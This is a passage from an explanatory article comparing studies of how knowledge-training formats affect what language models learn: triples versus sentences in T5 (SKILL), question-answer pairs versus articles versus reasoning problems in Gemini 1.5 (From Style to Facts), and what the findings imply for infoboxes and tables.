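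Half of the training examples in each case were ordinary web text, to keep the model from losing its general language ability. A third version of T5 received only additional web text, which controls for the extra training. Moiseev and colleagues then fine-tuned every version on four sets of questions and tested it without giving it any sources. The table shows the share of exact answers from the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters:

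| Additional training | FreebaseQA | WikiHop | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 24.8% | 42.2% | 32.3% |
| Web text | 44.1% | 22.2% | 41.0% | 31.1% |
| Triples and web text | 47.3% | 27.7% | 43.5% | 32.7% |
| Sentences and web text | 45.9% | 26.3% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

Triples and sentences gave similar results, differing by at most 1.4 points on any test across all three sizes of T5. The largest differences, on FreebaseQA and WikiHop, favoured triples. WikiHop's questions were generated from Wikidata triples, and FreebaseQA was built by matching existing questions and answers with Freebase triples, which may have given the triple-trained model a slight advantage.

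Neither kind of training helped much. Compared with no additional training, training on triples raised the largest model's scores by 2 to 3 points on the first two sets and by about 1 point or less on the others. Two methods with small effects will tend to produce similar scores, so the similarity is weaker evidence that the formats are equivalent than it first appears.

The smaller models also made more passes over the sentences (about 16) than over the triples (about 7), because there were fewer sentences. A KELM sentence covers more than two triples on average, so each fact appeared more often in sentence form, though the models had to fill in only one gap at a time.

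Training on triples had a much larger effect when the collection was small enough to memorise. Moiseev and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter T5 on 134,741 triples about films, going through them about 380 times. Its accuracy on questions that need one triple, such as which films an actor appeared in, rose from 24.5% to 71.5%. On questions that need two, such as who directed the films that a certain person wrote, it rose only from 32.7% to 33.6%. The model had stored many of the facts but had hardly improved at combining them. The experiment didn't include training on the same facts written as sentences, so it doesn't show whether sentences would have worked as well.

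### Questions, articles and reasoning problems

The two formats in *SKILL* are fairly similar, because both isolate a fact or two and leave a gap to fill. Ordinary articles are quite different from both. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) ran nearly 4,000 experiments to compare a wider range of formats, fine-tuning two of Google's Gemini 1.5 models.

In a preliminary test, Gemini 1.5 Pro was trained further on 259 Wikipedia articles about sports and weather events that took place after its original training. It then answered only 11% of questions about those events correctly.

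For the main experiments, they wrote facts about real and invented people, animals, companies and other subjects, and presented them as question-and-answer pairs, Wikipedia-style articles or reasoning problems. They kept the amount of training text per fact about the same. They used only test questions that a model could answer five times out of five when the relevant information was in its prompt. A wrong answer after training was therefore more likely to mean that the model couldn't retrieve the fact than that the question was too hard.

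Question-and-answer pairs worked best on nearly every test. They even beat articles when the test was to fill in a blank in an article. Zhao and colleagues found no simple explanation, since both formats contained the same facts at about the same density.

Reasoning was the exception, because models that could state a fact when asked directly often failed to use it to solve a problem. In one problem, for example, models had to work out how many members of the Australian parliament a diplomat could expect to meet in four years, using the fact that an earlier diplomat met 107. Training on reasoning problems helped with such tests but left the models worse at answering direct questions.

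Numbers were also harder to learn than names and categories, especially from articles. The models usually gave a wrong number of about the right size, such as 912 donors instead of 578. Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, although the training data grew in proportion.

### What carries over to infoboxes and tables

Neither *SKILL* nor *From Style to Facts* trained a model on infoboxes or tables. Unlike a triple, an infobox field usually leaves out its subject, so a model trained on "Born: 14 March 1879" alone would learn nothing about Einstein. Adding the page title makes the field almost a triple, so the results from *SKILL* probably apply to infobox fields that include it. They should also apply to table cells that include their page title and headers.

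Storing facts is also a different skill from reading evidence. *SKILL* found that triples and sentences taught T5 facts about equally well, but the test questions came without sources, so the model never had to find the right row or decide whether a cell supported a claim. The result therefore doesn't show that a fact-checker trained on sentences can read a table.

A fair comparison of stored facts would also have to match the content of the facts across formats. Infoboxes and tables contain many dates and figures, which Zhao and colleagues found hard to teach. A model trained on infoboxes or tables might store fewer facts than one trained on sentences just because its training data contained more numbers.

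A model could also learn the birth dates of Planck, Einstein, Curie and Bohr from four separate triples and still fail to work out that Planck was the eldest. The film experiment suggests this is a real risk, since learning individual triples barely helped T5 with questions that needed two of them. Training on whole tables might help by presenting the four dates together, but *SKILL* used only single triples and didn't test this.
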